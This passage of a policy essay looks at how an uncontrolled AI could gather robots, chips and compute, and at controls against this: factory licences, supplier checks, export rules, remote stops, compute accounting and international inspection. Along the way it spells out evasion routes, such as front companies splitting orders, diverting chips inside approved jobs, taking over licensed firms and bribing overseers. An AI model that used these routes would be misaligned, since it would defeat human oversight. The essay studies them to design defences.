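They also disagree about automating the long supply chains behind each product. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99% of many jobs and people to do the remaining tasks, such as loading a machine or repairing it when it jams. These tasks are scattered across the world, so a mine in Chile, for example, would still need someone on site. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining tasks at about the same time, just as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time.

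Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, as a sign that he was wrong. That number has roughly tripled in a year, but most of the new robots entertain, guide visitors or collect data, so the increase is little evidence yet of whether robots can replace the last few workers in a factory.

### Directing people and making chips

An uncontrolled AI wouldn't need robots at first. If its chips failed as rarely as those at the American research centre, a base with 758 H100s would need three or four replacement chips a year. Fans, cables and power supplies also fail, but a few ordinary technicians could probably do all the repairs and replacements.

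People could also do much larger jobs. Kokotajlo expects a superintelligence to begin by paying millions of people to build its factories, coaching unskilled workers through each step by phone. In the Forethought account, the first tenfold increase in output also comes from people. An AI in a hidden base could not hire that many people without attracting attention, but one that people had put in charge of a large company might hire them openly. Robots would matter most later, if the workers began to refuse or the AI wanted to be able to survive without them.

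Cotra would like researchers to work out how many people it takes to keep AI systems running and to track how that number falls. If it fell to a few thousand, she argues, coercing or recruiting them would become a realistic route to a takeover. This work would also show which jobs still gave people leverage over those systems.

An AI might depend on people for chipmaking longer than for robot assembly. Tesla set up a humanoid line in a few months, and makers of towel rails and vacuum-cleaner motors can supply robot parts. A new chip industry would need its own equivalent of ASML's machines and the unwritten skills Lee describes. An AI with plenty of robots but no chip plants could therefore build more robots much more easily than more computers.

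This would limit the AI's growth more than its survival. Most of its chips would probably still work after ten years, which might be long enough to learn how to make new ones.

The robots could also use a lot of computing power. If steering one takes as much as Karnofsky assumed for a human-level worker, an H100 can steer at most ten, so ten million robots would need at least a million H100s. Smaller models on board the robots could do much of the routine control, so the real number might be far lower. But as long as an AI steered its robots from data centres, shutting those down would stop the robots too.

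## Ways to control robot manufacturing

Governments already restrict trade in some robots, robot parts and machine tools. Officials who apply these rules look at where a product comes from, where it is going and what it can do, and they have no particular reason to ask whether an AI placed the order. Five controls could make it harder for an uncontrolled AI to build robots in large numbers, but most exist only as extensions of rules made for other purposes.

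| Control | Closest existing rule or proposal | Status as a control on robot manufacture |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for large robot factories | A US candidate's plan for automation permits, to protect jobs | Inferred by analogy |
| Customer checks by parts makers and contract manufacturers | Japanese duties on exporters of sensitive goods | Inferred, beyond those exports |
| Export licences for precision machine tools | Controls in Japan and other countries | Law, made for military reasons |
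| Robot register with a stop function | EU emergency-stop rules and a Californian county proposal, both for safety | Inferred by analogy |
| Named person in charge of an automated factory | The same county proposal, which includes on-site supervision | Inferred by analogy |

### The robot rules of 2026

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission put foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids, on its Covered List. New models on the list can't get the approval that most electronic devices need before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States. Models already approved can stay on sale. In a fact sheet, the FCC (2026) cites dependence on foreign suppliers and the danger that outsiders could spy through the robots or "remotely commandeer" them.

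Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot counts as domestic only if it is made in the US and domestic parts account for more than 65% of its component costs, rising to 75% in 2029. This test is hard to meet with Chinese actuators, which Morgan Stanley estimated cost about $22,000 for one humanoid in 2025, according to 24 Kanal's *Китай вводит новые экспортные правила, которые повлияют на технологический сектор США* (2026). A robot with those actuators would pass the 65% threshold only if its components cost more than about $62,900 in total ($22,000 ÷ 0.35) and all the others were American.

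The listing leaves out fixed industrial robots and parts sold separately. Manufacturers can also ask the Department of War for an exemption, and Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) reports that the department has granted these in batches since September. Applicants must disclose their owners and suppliers and say how much factory space they plan to add in the United States. The listing therefore encourages American firms to build more robot factories, whereas a control on robot-building capacity would discourage this. In October, a US proclamation declared that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, but it has not yet changed any tariff or quota.

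China's rule restricts exports from 29 December 2026. According to the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 海关总署公布对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制的决定* (2026), exporters will need a licence for legged robots that meet any one of several criteria, such as weighing at least 80 kg with the battery or having a top speed of at least 20 km/h. They will also need one for joints designed for those robots if the joints exceed both 200 newton-metres of torque (turning force) and 100 newton-metres per kilogram. The Standard's *China to impose export controls on some legged robots, related items* reports that the ministry's spokesman mentioned reconnaissance and bomb disposal as military uses.

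It is unclear how many humanoids the rule covers. Read literally, an explanatory note exempts one- and two-legged robots that cannot be joined together into a controlled machine, which would leave out most humanoids and their joints. But The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes the rule as a curb on advanced humanoids, while UBTECH, one of the main makers, said the rule would not directly affect its business. The controls on software and technology are broader and apply to all legged robots. None of these controls limit what factories in China may make for customers there.

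### Licences for large factories

A factory licence would make it illegal to produce more than a set number of robots a year without a government's permission. There seems to be no well-known published proposal to license robot factories as a safeguard against an uncontrolled AI. The physicist Max Tegmark told Canadian members of parliament that robots vastly smarter than people could build robot factories and make new robots. He asked for safety standards for AI products, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

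Bill de Blasio proposed something closer to a factory licence when he was running for US president. He wanted to require a federal agency's approval for any increase in automation that would displace workers. The Daily Economy's *The Worst Regulation Ever Proposed*, a hostile account, describes conditions about new jobs and severance pay. Officials would have had to find out who lost work, but they would not have had to check who controlled the machines.

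Under a licensing scheme aimed at AI, inspectors would check a factory's owners, funding, customers and control software before production began and at each renewal. They would need to measure capacity as well as output, because a plant making 900 robots a year might have assembly lines for 9,000. They would also need to count robots as they came off the line, since sales figures would not include any that the company kept. An AI building an independent base would probably keep many to work in its own factories.

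If the licensing threshold were 1,000 robots a year, the leading humanoid makers would need licences and most university laboratories would not. An AI could not openly convert a car plant, as Kokotajlo imagines, without somebody explaining to officials what the robots were for. But it could run ten workshops under different names, each making 900 robots, and have 9,000 after a year. It could also take over a company that already had a licence, or build in a country that didn't require one. The ten workshops would all have to buy motors and gears, though, so their suppliers might notice them even if the licensing agency did not.

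### Customer checks by suppliers

Before a first large delivery, a parts maker would confirm who owns the customer, what machine the parts are for and where the customer will assemble it. It would check again if the orders grew. Contract manufacturers, which build products to other companies' designs, can judge better because they see the whole machine.

Japan requires something similar for exports of sensitive goods. Under the 2021 draft of the rules, exporters had to confirm what the goods were for and who would use them. If the buyer intended to supply the goods to someone else, the exporter also had to establish how that party would use them. CISTEC (2021), a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls, quotes the draft in its comments.

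Such checks depend on how well the company carries them out. METI's *安全保障貿易管理について* (2023), training material from Japan's trade ministry, describes a carbon-fibre maker that had a licence to export to China but left the customer checks to its local subsidiary. Some of the fibre reached companies the licence did not cover. In another case, police referred a precision-equipment maker and its president to prosecutors on suspicion of trying to send high-performance motors to China without a licence, although the ministry had already told the company it needed one. The motors could be used in military drones. These are the cases officials discovered, so they don't show how often the checks fail.

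With checks on robot parts, an AI could not simply order motors for hundreds of robot hands through a company that had no product and no engineer able to discuss the design. But it could still get them through a real robotics start-up, because such firms buy the same parts. Small quantities would be even harder to control. 24 Kanal cites a report that Silicon Valley start-ups often bring parts from China in suitcases.

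### Export licences for machine tools

Many countries already have laws controlling precision machine tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than 40 countries that does not include China, agrees on lists of goods to control for military reasons, and each national government makes its own decisions on licences.

According to 愛傳媒's *日本嚴控五軸機床軟硬體出口 衝擊大陸航空、半導體、軍工等精密製造* (2026), an opinion article from Taiwan, the gear units in robot joints depend on high-precision five-axis machines, which can cut complicated shapes without anyone repositioning the metal. Japan accounts for more than 40% of world exports of high-end five-axis machines, according to the article.

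Japan tightened its export controls on high-end machine tools on 16 August 2026. Exporters of the most precise five-axis machines now need approval for each case instead of a bulk licence, and a decision takes 45 to 180 days, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Japan officially implements new export control regulations on high-end machine tools* (2026). The controls also cover important parts, maintenance by the manufacturer and remote technical support. Ordinary three-axis and basic five-axis machines are still exempt.

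If METI refused a licence, an AI's front company could not import the best Japanese machines or have the manufacturer maintain them. It could still buy finished gears, use less precise machines or take over a factory that already had the Japanese ones.

China's progress suggests that machine-tool controls can leave a country behind in the most advanced machines without stopping it from building an industry. 愛傳媒 reports that China makes 59.5% of its five-axis machines itself, but that Chinese firms have at most 38.7% of the domestic market for the advanced systems that control them. *日本は「工作機械カード」で中国を抑え込めるのか？* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, cites German industry figures that put China first in machine-tool exports, with 21.6% of the world total. Those figures cover machine tools of every quality, so they are weak evidence about the most precise ones. The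 article argues that restrictions only speed up domestic development, though it concedes that China's best machines still trail the world's best.

Japan also uses locks that disable a machine tool when somebody moves it. METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）１に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について* (2009) describes a device that requires a password or similar authentication after a move. Buyers who accepted the lock could move a machine within the same country without first asking the exporter, as long as the owner and user stayed the same. In 2014 METI made the lock a condition for selling from stock in a large group of countries. CISTEC's *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015) asked METI to exempt seven Asian markets, complaining that Japanese manufacturers already carried a heavier burden than Western ones.

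The locks appear to work at least some of the time. In *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021), the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association and CISTEC asked for leniency when a buyer had moved, resold or re-exported a machine without permission but the lock had left it unable to cut. This implies that some buyers break their promises and that the lock then stops some of the machines, but it doesn't show how many buyers get around the lock. A lock could prevent an AI from moving a machine out of a licensed factory into a secret one, but it would make no difference if the AI controlled the licensed factory.

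### Registered robots with a stop function

Manufacturers could enter each robot in a national register before it leaves the factory, and sellers could report every change of owner. Each robot would also have a stop function that the authorities could use and the owner could not remove.

The EU's Machinery Regulation requires emergency stops on most machines, but it only applies from January 2027, so it has no track record yet. It is meant to protect people from injury, and an emergency stop only helps somebody who can reach it. In San Mateo County, California, a county supervisor has proposed requiring permits and emergency kill switches for humanoid robots. Palo Alto Daily Post's *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots* (2026) reports that he is concerned about health and safety, fire and layoffs. Neither measure would give the authorities a way to stop robots remotely.

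A remote stop would let the authorities disable robots that an AI had bought or hijacked, but not robots it had built itself, unless the stop function was in a part it had to buy. That part could be the motor drive, the electronics that supply current to a joint, which could require a renewable licence like those proposed for chips. But motor drives don't need the most advanced chips, so an AI with a modest electronics workshop could probably make its own.

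As with chips, anyone who stole the signing key could shut down other people's machines. A compulsory remote stop would also give outsiders another way to take control of robots. Engineers could reduce the danger by letting the signal halt a robot but never steer it, though a robot that halts while lifting a hospital patient could still hurt someone.

Owners would also have a commercial reason to object to remote locks. A Chinese commentator cited by 愛傳媒 claims that Japanese manufacturers remotely locked machine tools after factories simply moved or adjusted them, then charged high fees to unlock them. Buyers who fear this will prefer machines without a lock, whether or not the claim is true.

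### A person in charge of each automated factory

Regulators could require a largely automated factory to have a named person able to shut it down, as with a licence for computing power. Labour inspectors would interview that person before the factory opened, interview any replacement, and test the shutdown on unannounced visits. The switch should physically cut the power, because an AI that controlled the factory's software could disable an on-screen button.

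The San Mateo proposal would similarly require a trained person on site to supervise permitted robots at all times. A European Parliament draft motion went in nearly the opposite direction. Fortune (2016) reports that it asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots legal status as "electronic persons". Germany's engineering association, VDMA, called the proposals too complicated and too early. Legal status for robots could make it harder to hold anyone responsible for a factory, because its owners might argue that the robots were responsible for themselves.

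If the law required a named person to be in charge of each factory, an AI could not lawfully run one without at least one human who might refuse an instruction or call the police. But the AI could bribe that person or lie about who the customer was. One manager also couldn't follow everything the machines did in a plant with thousands of robots. Requiring a second person from an independent inspection company would make bribery harder, at the cost of another salary.

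### An order for 1,000 humanoids

A front company buying actuators for 1,000 humanoid robots would need 30,000 small motors for the hands, assuming 15 per hand, the lower of the two figures the Leili executive gave. If the rest of each body has 28 larger actuators, the company would need another 28,000. At Morgan Stanley's prices, all of these actuators would cost about $22 million from Chinese suppliers or $58 million from elsewhere.

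Suppose suppliers must check any customer ordering parts for at least 100 robots a year, and a factory needs a licence to make 1,000. If a company divides an order for robot parts equally among 20 Chinese suppliers, each receives an order worth about $1.1 million for 1,500 hand motors and 1,400 larger actuators, enough for 50 robots.

| Check | Status | One supplier | Twenty suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
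| Customer check at 100 robots' worth of parts | Inferred | Triggered | Not triggered |
| The same check, with suppliers sharing order records | Inferred | Triggered | Triggered if the buyer uses one name |
| Chinese export licence for powerful joints | Law from 29 December 2026 | Only for joints above both limits and designed for a controlled robot | Exactly the same, as there is no minimum quantity |
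| US listing of foreign robots | Law | Not triggered by parts alone | Not triggered by parts alone |
| Japanese export licence for machine tools | Law | Not triggered by an order for parts | Not triggered by an order for parts |
| Factory licence at 1,000 robots a year | Inferred | Triggered if one plant assembles them all | Triggered if one plant assembles them all |

Splitting the order gets around a limit on quantity but not a limit on what a part can do. The Chinese rule also makes exporters declare the specifications of goods that fall just short of the limits, and customs officers can hold a shipment while they query the declaration. An exporter of joints rated at 195 newton-metres would therefore leave a record even though it didn't need a licence. But if the front company assembled the robots in China, it would export nothing, so no Chinese export check would apply.

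An AI could order from 20 suppliers through 20 front companies, so that no customer's name appeared twice. Suppliers could then compare delivery addresses. If the joints were custom-made, suppliers could also compare the drawings, because joints for the same robot would have to match. Comparing drawings would not identify a buyer of catalogue parts.

The front company might do better to buy complete robots. At the 2025 average price, 1,000 humanoids would cost about $24 million, only slightly more than the Chinese actuators alone, though many would be too small for factory work. Checks would therefore need to cover sales of finished robots as well as parts.

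### Ordinary uses of robot parts

Manufacturers of household appliances and cars buy many of the same motors as robot makers. If the motor maker Leili had to check all its customers, more than 99% of the business it examined would be unrelated to robots. Broad rules would be expensive and would make the few suspicious orders hard to find among thousands of harmless ones.

A government could start by controlling the few components that are hard to replace. The US listing of foreign drones is too broad to copy. It names categories as general as motors, batteries and sensors, according to Mondaq's *In Unexpected First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*. China's limits for joints are a better model because they cover only parts that are strong, light for their strength and designed for a particular kind of robot. Precision gears and hands with good touch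 sensors would be other candidates.

But narrow limits are easier to design around. A joint rated at 199 newton-metres would need no Chinese licence and might do nearly all of the same work. An AI might also accept heavier or clumsier robots than a commercial buyer would, because the robots would only have to work in factories it had designed for them. Controls on a few components could make its robots worse and more expensive, but would probably not stop it from making them.

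### Production in China

Chinese companies make about 97% of humanoids, so a licensing scheme in the United States and Europe alone would cover very little of the world's production. It would also put American and European manufacturers at a further disadvantage.

The same concentration would let Beijing control much of robot manufacturing by itself. Its export rule already defines legged robots and their joints in technical terms, and officials could reuse those definitions in a domestic licence. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University analyst, told Bloomberg that China is systematically controlling technologies in which its firms play a key role. That suggests the government is more interested in leverage over other countries than in limiting its own factories. However, its economic planners have warned of a bubble in humanoid robotics, so they may have their own reasons to want fewer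 new plants.

Other countries have some leverage too. According to Soha's *Trung Quốc bất ngờ 'giữ nghề'*, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says China's makers of traditional robots still depend on parts from the United States and elsewhere. An agreement could have each government check the parts its own companies make best. But under the rules of 2026, the United States and China are cutting each other off, which gives both a reason to build complete supply chains at home. An AI refused parts in one country could then look for them in the other.

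### The cost of delay

Slowing robot production would delay its benefits to people. Forethought expects cheap physical labour to help relieve hunger and disease and to give everyone the material comfort that only the very rich have now. It also expects rival states to compete for the military technology, so a government that delayed its own factories would worry about falling behind.

Today's humanoids mostly entertain people and help researchers, so little would be lost by delaying them. This is a reason to set up registers and factory licences early, while there are few companies to deal with. Forethought also sees a benefit in slower growth, because many of the ways an AI might overthrow humanity depend on controlling new physical infrastructure.

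Licensing delays would slow growth much more once robots were building the factories that make more robots. Suppose the number of robots doubles every year. A single three-month wait for a licence would leave about 16% fewer robots at any later date (1 − 2^−0.25). But if every doubling required new factories and each round of approvals took three months, the doubling time would rise to 15 months. After five years there would be 16 times as many robots as at the start instead of 32 times. A government could avoid most of this delay by approving several years of expansion at once for a company it trusted, but an AI that later gained control of that company could expand production for years without another check.

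## When the AI already has lawful access or a government's protection

Most of these controls take effect when somebody asks for chips, servers or robot parts. An AI that takes over a licensed company doesn't need to ask, because it gains the company's permissions along with its machines. An AI inside the company that developed it, or one that a government has decided to supply, doesn't need to ask either. Checks on buyers and renters would not stop any of these AIs, so people inside the company, regulators or other governments would have to stop them.

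### The developer's own cluster

A leading developer owns or rents far more accelerators than a hidden AI could easily obtain, and it already runs many copies of its models on them for research and testing. An AI that diverted some of these machines for its own purposes would not need an account, a front company or any money.

In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR concluded that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR also concluded that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

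For that to be reassuring, somebody must first have a reason to investigate. Internal accounting of compute could provide one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe such accounting as a way for governments to check each other's data centres. The operator records what its chips have been doing, and inspectors test the records. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden job. A developer could do the same calculation for itself each month:

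unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours in the month − chip-hours used by approved jobs − recorded idle time.

Accounting for chip-hours is much better at exposing a large diversion than a small one. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the accounts are accurate to within 1%, 720,000 chip-hours could disappear unnoticed, enough to run 1,000 chips all month. On Karnofsky's figures, those chips could support 10,000 AI workers. To notice the loss of a single server with eight H100s, the accounts would have to be accurate to within 0.008%.

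An agent could also hide its work inside an approved job, for example by requesting 1,000 chips for an experiment that needs 900. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning a sample of declared jobs on trusted machines. If the second run gives the same result with 10% fewer chip-hours, the company should investigate how the rest were used. Rival governments would struggle to find a data centre they both trusted for this, but a company checking itself needs only a separate cluster that its AI agents cannot reach. It should also compare its records with readings from electricity meters outside the agents' control, in case an agent has altered the records.

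Scher and Thiergart also propose restricting the connections around a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but have only a slow link to the outside, which is enough for text but not for joining a larger training run. This would also make it harder for an AI to copy itself elsewhere. At 1 megabyte per second, moving 500 GB of weights out of the building would take nearly six days instead of minutes.

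Developers also need to decide in advance what to do if they find a diversion. Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe AI development, reviewed public documents from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It found that most of these companies had not published or demonstrated a plan for a model that tries to evade human control (Inc. Russia, 2026). OpenAI scored best overall, and Anthropic and Meta scored worst. Guidelight wants a plan to specify which permissions the company would withdraw, who could continue working with the model and when to shut it down completely.

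A company may have a plan that it keeps private. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer, notes that a company could be sued for misleading advertising if it broke a very specific public promise. OpenAI says it has a shutdown procedure and has already used it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would require large developers to maintain a technical means of emergency shutdown. This would be more useful than any check on customers if the AI was running on its developer's own machines, but only if someone was willing to shut down the company's most valuable product.

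### Companies that AIs run in practice

In Karnofsky's scenario of widespread AI, companies give AIs control of servers, purchasing and factories because it is profitable, and nobody has to break the law. An AI that orders 500 more accelerators for a growing company may just be doing its job well. If it later stopped following instructions, it would already be running much of what it needed for a physical base.

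An AI cannot legally own these assets in the United States. No state treats AI as a legal person, and several have passed laws to prevent it from becoming one. Idaho ruled out personhood for AI in 2022. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also prevent an AI from owning property or serving as a company director.

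Under these laws, an AI could not go to court to recover machines that the authorities had seized, though the human owner still could. But the laws do little to limit what an AI can do on a company's behalf. Automated ordering depends on a rule in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, that lets software form a binding contract for a company even if no person has read the terms.

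Company law also leaves some room for an AI to control a company. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires a corporation's directors to be human, but its rules for limited liability companies are more flexible. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that somebody could set up a limited liability company, bind it to follow an AI's decisions and then leave it with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. An AI would probably do better to work through a company whose human owner followed the AI's suggestions.

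An owner who means to stay in charge may still lose control gradually. Suppose a purchasing AI proposes 480 orders in an eight-hour day and a manager has to approve each one. She has one minute per order, and if the AI has usually been right, she will probably approve almost everything. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, raised a similar worry about military commanders in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Managers face less danger, but a company that checks every order may lose business to one that doesn't.

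One response would be to cap the assets that an AI may control without human approval. It would be better to count accelerators, robots and factories than dollars, because a dollar limit would cover a lot of harmless trading software. The cap could limit how many of these an AI may add, but not simply how many it operates, because cloud providers already use software to manage far more than 758 H100s. An AI that can expand a company's computing capacity by 5% a month without approval could double it in about 14 months. With a limit of 10% a year, doubling would take just over seven years.

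Companies could get around a cap by dividing their assets among subsidiaries. Copies of one model might also work for hundreds of unrelated companies, each well below the limit. Regulators would therefore need to know how much hardware each widely used model controls across all companies, even if they might not want to cap the total. They would need that figure to decide how many companies could safely depend on the same model.

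The law could also require companies to show who makes their decisions. For each large purchase, they would record who proposed it, who approved it and what the approver changed. If a manager accepted 10,000 of an AI's proposals without changing any, the proposals might be excellent, or the manager might not be reading them. A regulator could find out more by asking the company to operate without the AI for a day, because an owner who cannot shut the AI down without ruining the company has much less control than the law assumes.

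The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have argued for letting AIs own property and make contracts, because AIs with these rights would have more to gain from peaceful trade with people than from conflict. Open ownership would also be easier to monitor than ownership through fronts. But legal protection would make an AI's property harder to seize, and protection from seizure is much of what an uncontrolled AI would want from a physical base. The case for property rights is therefore stronger for modest holdings than for data centres and robot factories.

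### What a host government can provide

A government could help an uncontrolled AI without intending to. It might not know the AI is there, or might not want to scare off investors by enforcing its own rules. It could also help deliberately, perhaps in return for money or military advice, because it believes it can control the AI.

| What the government does | What the AI gains | What other governments could do |
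|---|---|---|
| Fails to notice the AI | Time to expand | Share evidence and ask for a search |
| Has rules but doesn't enforce them | Servers and parts without serious checks | Make chip exports depend on enforcement |
| Supplies chips and electricity | Growth at public expense | Ask for inspections and restrict supplies |
| Protects the site by force | Safety from police and foreign inspectors | Negotiate, impose sanctions or threaten force |

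If the government claims that the AI is its own system and under control, it could demonstrate this by shutting the system down in front of inspectors. The government might refuse even if the claim were true, because the inspectors could learn military secrets. Other countries would then have to decide whether it was running an ordinary secret weapons programme or had lost control of its AI.

### What an international arrangement would need

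Scher and Thiergart examined how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of worldwide controls that would prevent very large training runs. One member of the team works for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. Both proposals mainly cover training, so an arrangement against an uncontrolled AI would have to extend them to inference.

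Governments would first declare their data centres and the chips in them. International inspectors could then count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave the site. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed access, whereas many of the more technical methods need years of research. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. They warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could work together on a large training run, so inspectors might have to inspect fairly small sites. Inspectors would have to cover much smaller sites still to catch an AI that only runs copies of itself.

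Inspectors would also need access to undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request an inspection of another member's territory at short notice, but no member used this power in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. An AI agreement could reduce this problem by letting inspectors choose some sites themselves. Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and protection for whistleblowers, which could expose a site whose chips were missing from the records.

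Shared customer records would deal with an AI that rents a little computing power in each of several countries. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a worldwide register of chips and identity checks on those who buy or use them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, outlines a system in which developers notify a government or international body before a large training run. Cloud providers would confirm the notification before giving developers access. Countries could restrict large-scale computing to certified developers from participating countries, giving other countries a reason to join. But the brief warns that developers could rent in a country outside the system, and an AI could do the same.

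Governments will be reluctant to share a full list of customers with rivals, because it could reveal military projects and trade secrets. They could instead share only warnings about suspicious customers, or let an international office compare encrypted records. For sensitive checks, the Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. The most optimistic estimate is that security hardware rival states could trust would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it is impossible.

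The arrangement would need ways to find breaches and respond to them. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their system to taxation, in which employers withhold some tax in advance and auditors later look for anything unpaid. Licences would prevent some violations and inspections would find others. Regulators could then seize chips or fine the data centre. These penalties work only if the host government is willing to impose them. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out of their study.

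Inspections can warn other countries about a nuclear programme without giving them a way to stop it if the government won't cooperate. International inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's nuclear declarations in the early 1990s, but the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Refusing to sell chips to a country that sheltered an AI would have a similar weakness. Such sanctions could slow the growth of the AI's physical base, but would not soon shut it down, because the chips already there could keep working for years.

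An agreement should set out the response in advance. The host government might have a day to answer a warning and then have to suspend the suspected machines while inspectors examined them. If it refused, the other members would stop supplying chips and spare parts, and perhaps cut the country's data links. An attack on the data centre could start a war, so the agreement would need to require very strong evidence before members considered one.

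Scher and Thiergart also suggest training AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. This would not affect an AI that had already escaped control, but it could make other AIs less likely to help it. They think such training is probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of work, but might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

### Where American and Chinese talks stand

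The United States and China have announced nothing like this arrangement, but they agreed to an official dialogue on AI during President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). In September they added a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. The dialogue would cover AI's risks and benefits and meet again by November, according to descriptions from both governments quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

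On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Six days later, the US government announced its rule on remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule.

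Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that AI should not take major military action without human involvement. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

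The incident channel is the most useful result so far for dealing with an uncontrolled AI. If American or Chinese investigators traced one to a data centre in the other country, they could alert that country's government quickly. Speed matters because an AI can copy itself to another country within hours. But neither government has announced a duty to search the site, preserve evidence or shut down the machines after an alert.

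Trump's position is unclear. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA reports that he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which seems to rule out an international inspectorate. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

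### Whether controls concentrate power

Tight controls could leave most of the world's computing power with a few licensed companies and governments. Those companies could charge more and shut out competitors, and a government that controlled the licences could favour its allies or use the clusters against its opponents. The largest clusters would also become more valuable targets for an AI. Scher and Thiergart say that centralising compute makes an agreement easier to verify because fewer governments have to take part, so some of this concentration would be deliberate. Sastry and colleagues list centralised power among the risks of poorly designed compute controls.

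Suppose the world has 10 million H100s, and each company that owns some has an independent 2% chance each year of losing control of all its H100s to an AI.

| | 100 companies with 100,000 H100s each | Four companies with 2.5 million H100s each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of at least one takeover in a year | 87% | 8% |
| AI workers that one captured cluster could run | 1 million | 25 million |
| Average number of H100s lost per year | 200,000 | 200,000 |

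Concentration doesn't change the average loss in this example, but it replaces frequent smaller losses with rare, much larger ones. Many small companies are better if people can usually find and shut down a captured cluster, but four companies are better if a million AI workers would be enough to make an AI impossible to stop, because a takeover of any kind is less likely. The 2% figure is an assumption. Large companies can afford better security, but they also attract more determined attacks. A hundred companies that all use the same model might also lose control at the same time.

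Supporters of controls can reply that compute is already concentrated. The Scientific Advisory Board notes that only a few companies have the resources to develop the most advanced models, and leaving those companies alone would not spread their power. This is a good argument for supervising them, but it doesn't justify rules that make it harder for others to catch up. The limits on chip production that Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss could have that effect, since existing owners would keep their chips while newcomers competed for a restricted supply.

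Licences need not have the same effect if a government grants one to every applicant that meets published conditions, decides quickly and allows appeals to an independent court. Exempting small users would also help, though it would leave an AI more places to hide. The companies with the largest clusters should have the strictest duties, including internal accounting, outside inspections and regular shutdown tests. Otherwise licensing would protect them from competitors without making their own machines safer.

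Companies can also divide a large cluster into sections with separate passwords and staff, so that an AI that captured one section would not automatically control the rest. Slow links between sections would help contain it, but would also make the cluster worse at training large models, so companies would resist using them everywhere.

Licensing controls are weaker when the licence holder is a government. A court can overrule a licensing agency, but it may have little power over a secret military data centre, and a leader who controls both the agency and the data centre could ignore the court. If several governments jointly owned some data centres and each could shut them down, it would be harder for one government to misuse them. But any partner could also stop the machines during a political dispute, so governments would probably keep their most important systems elsewhere.
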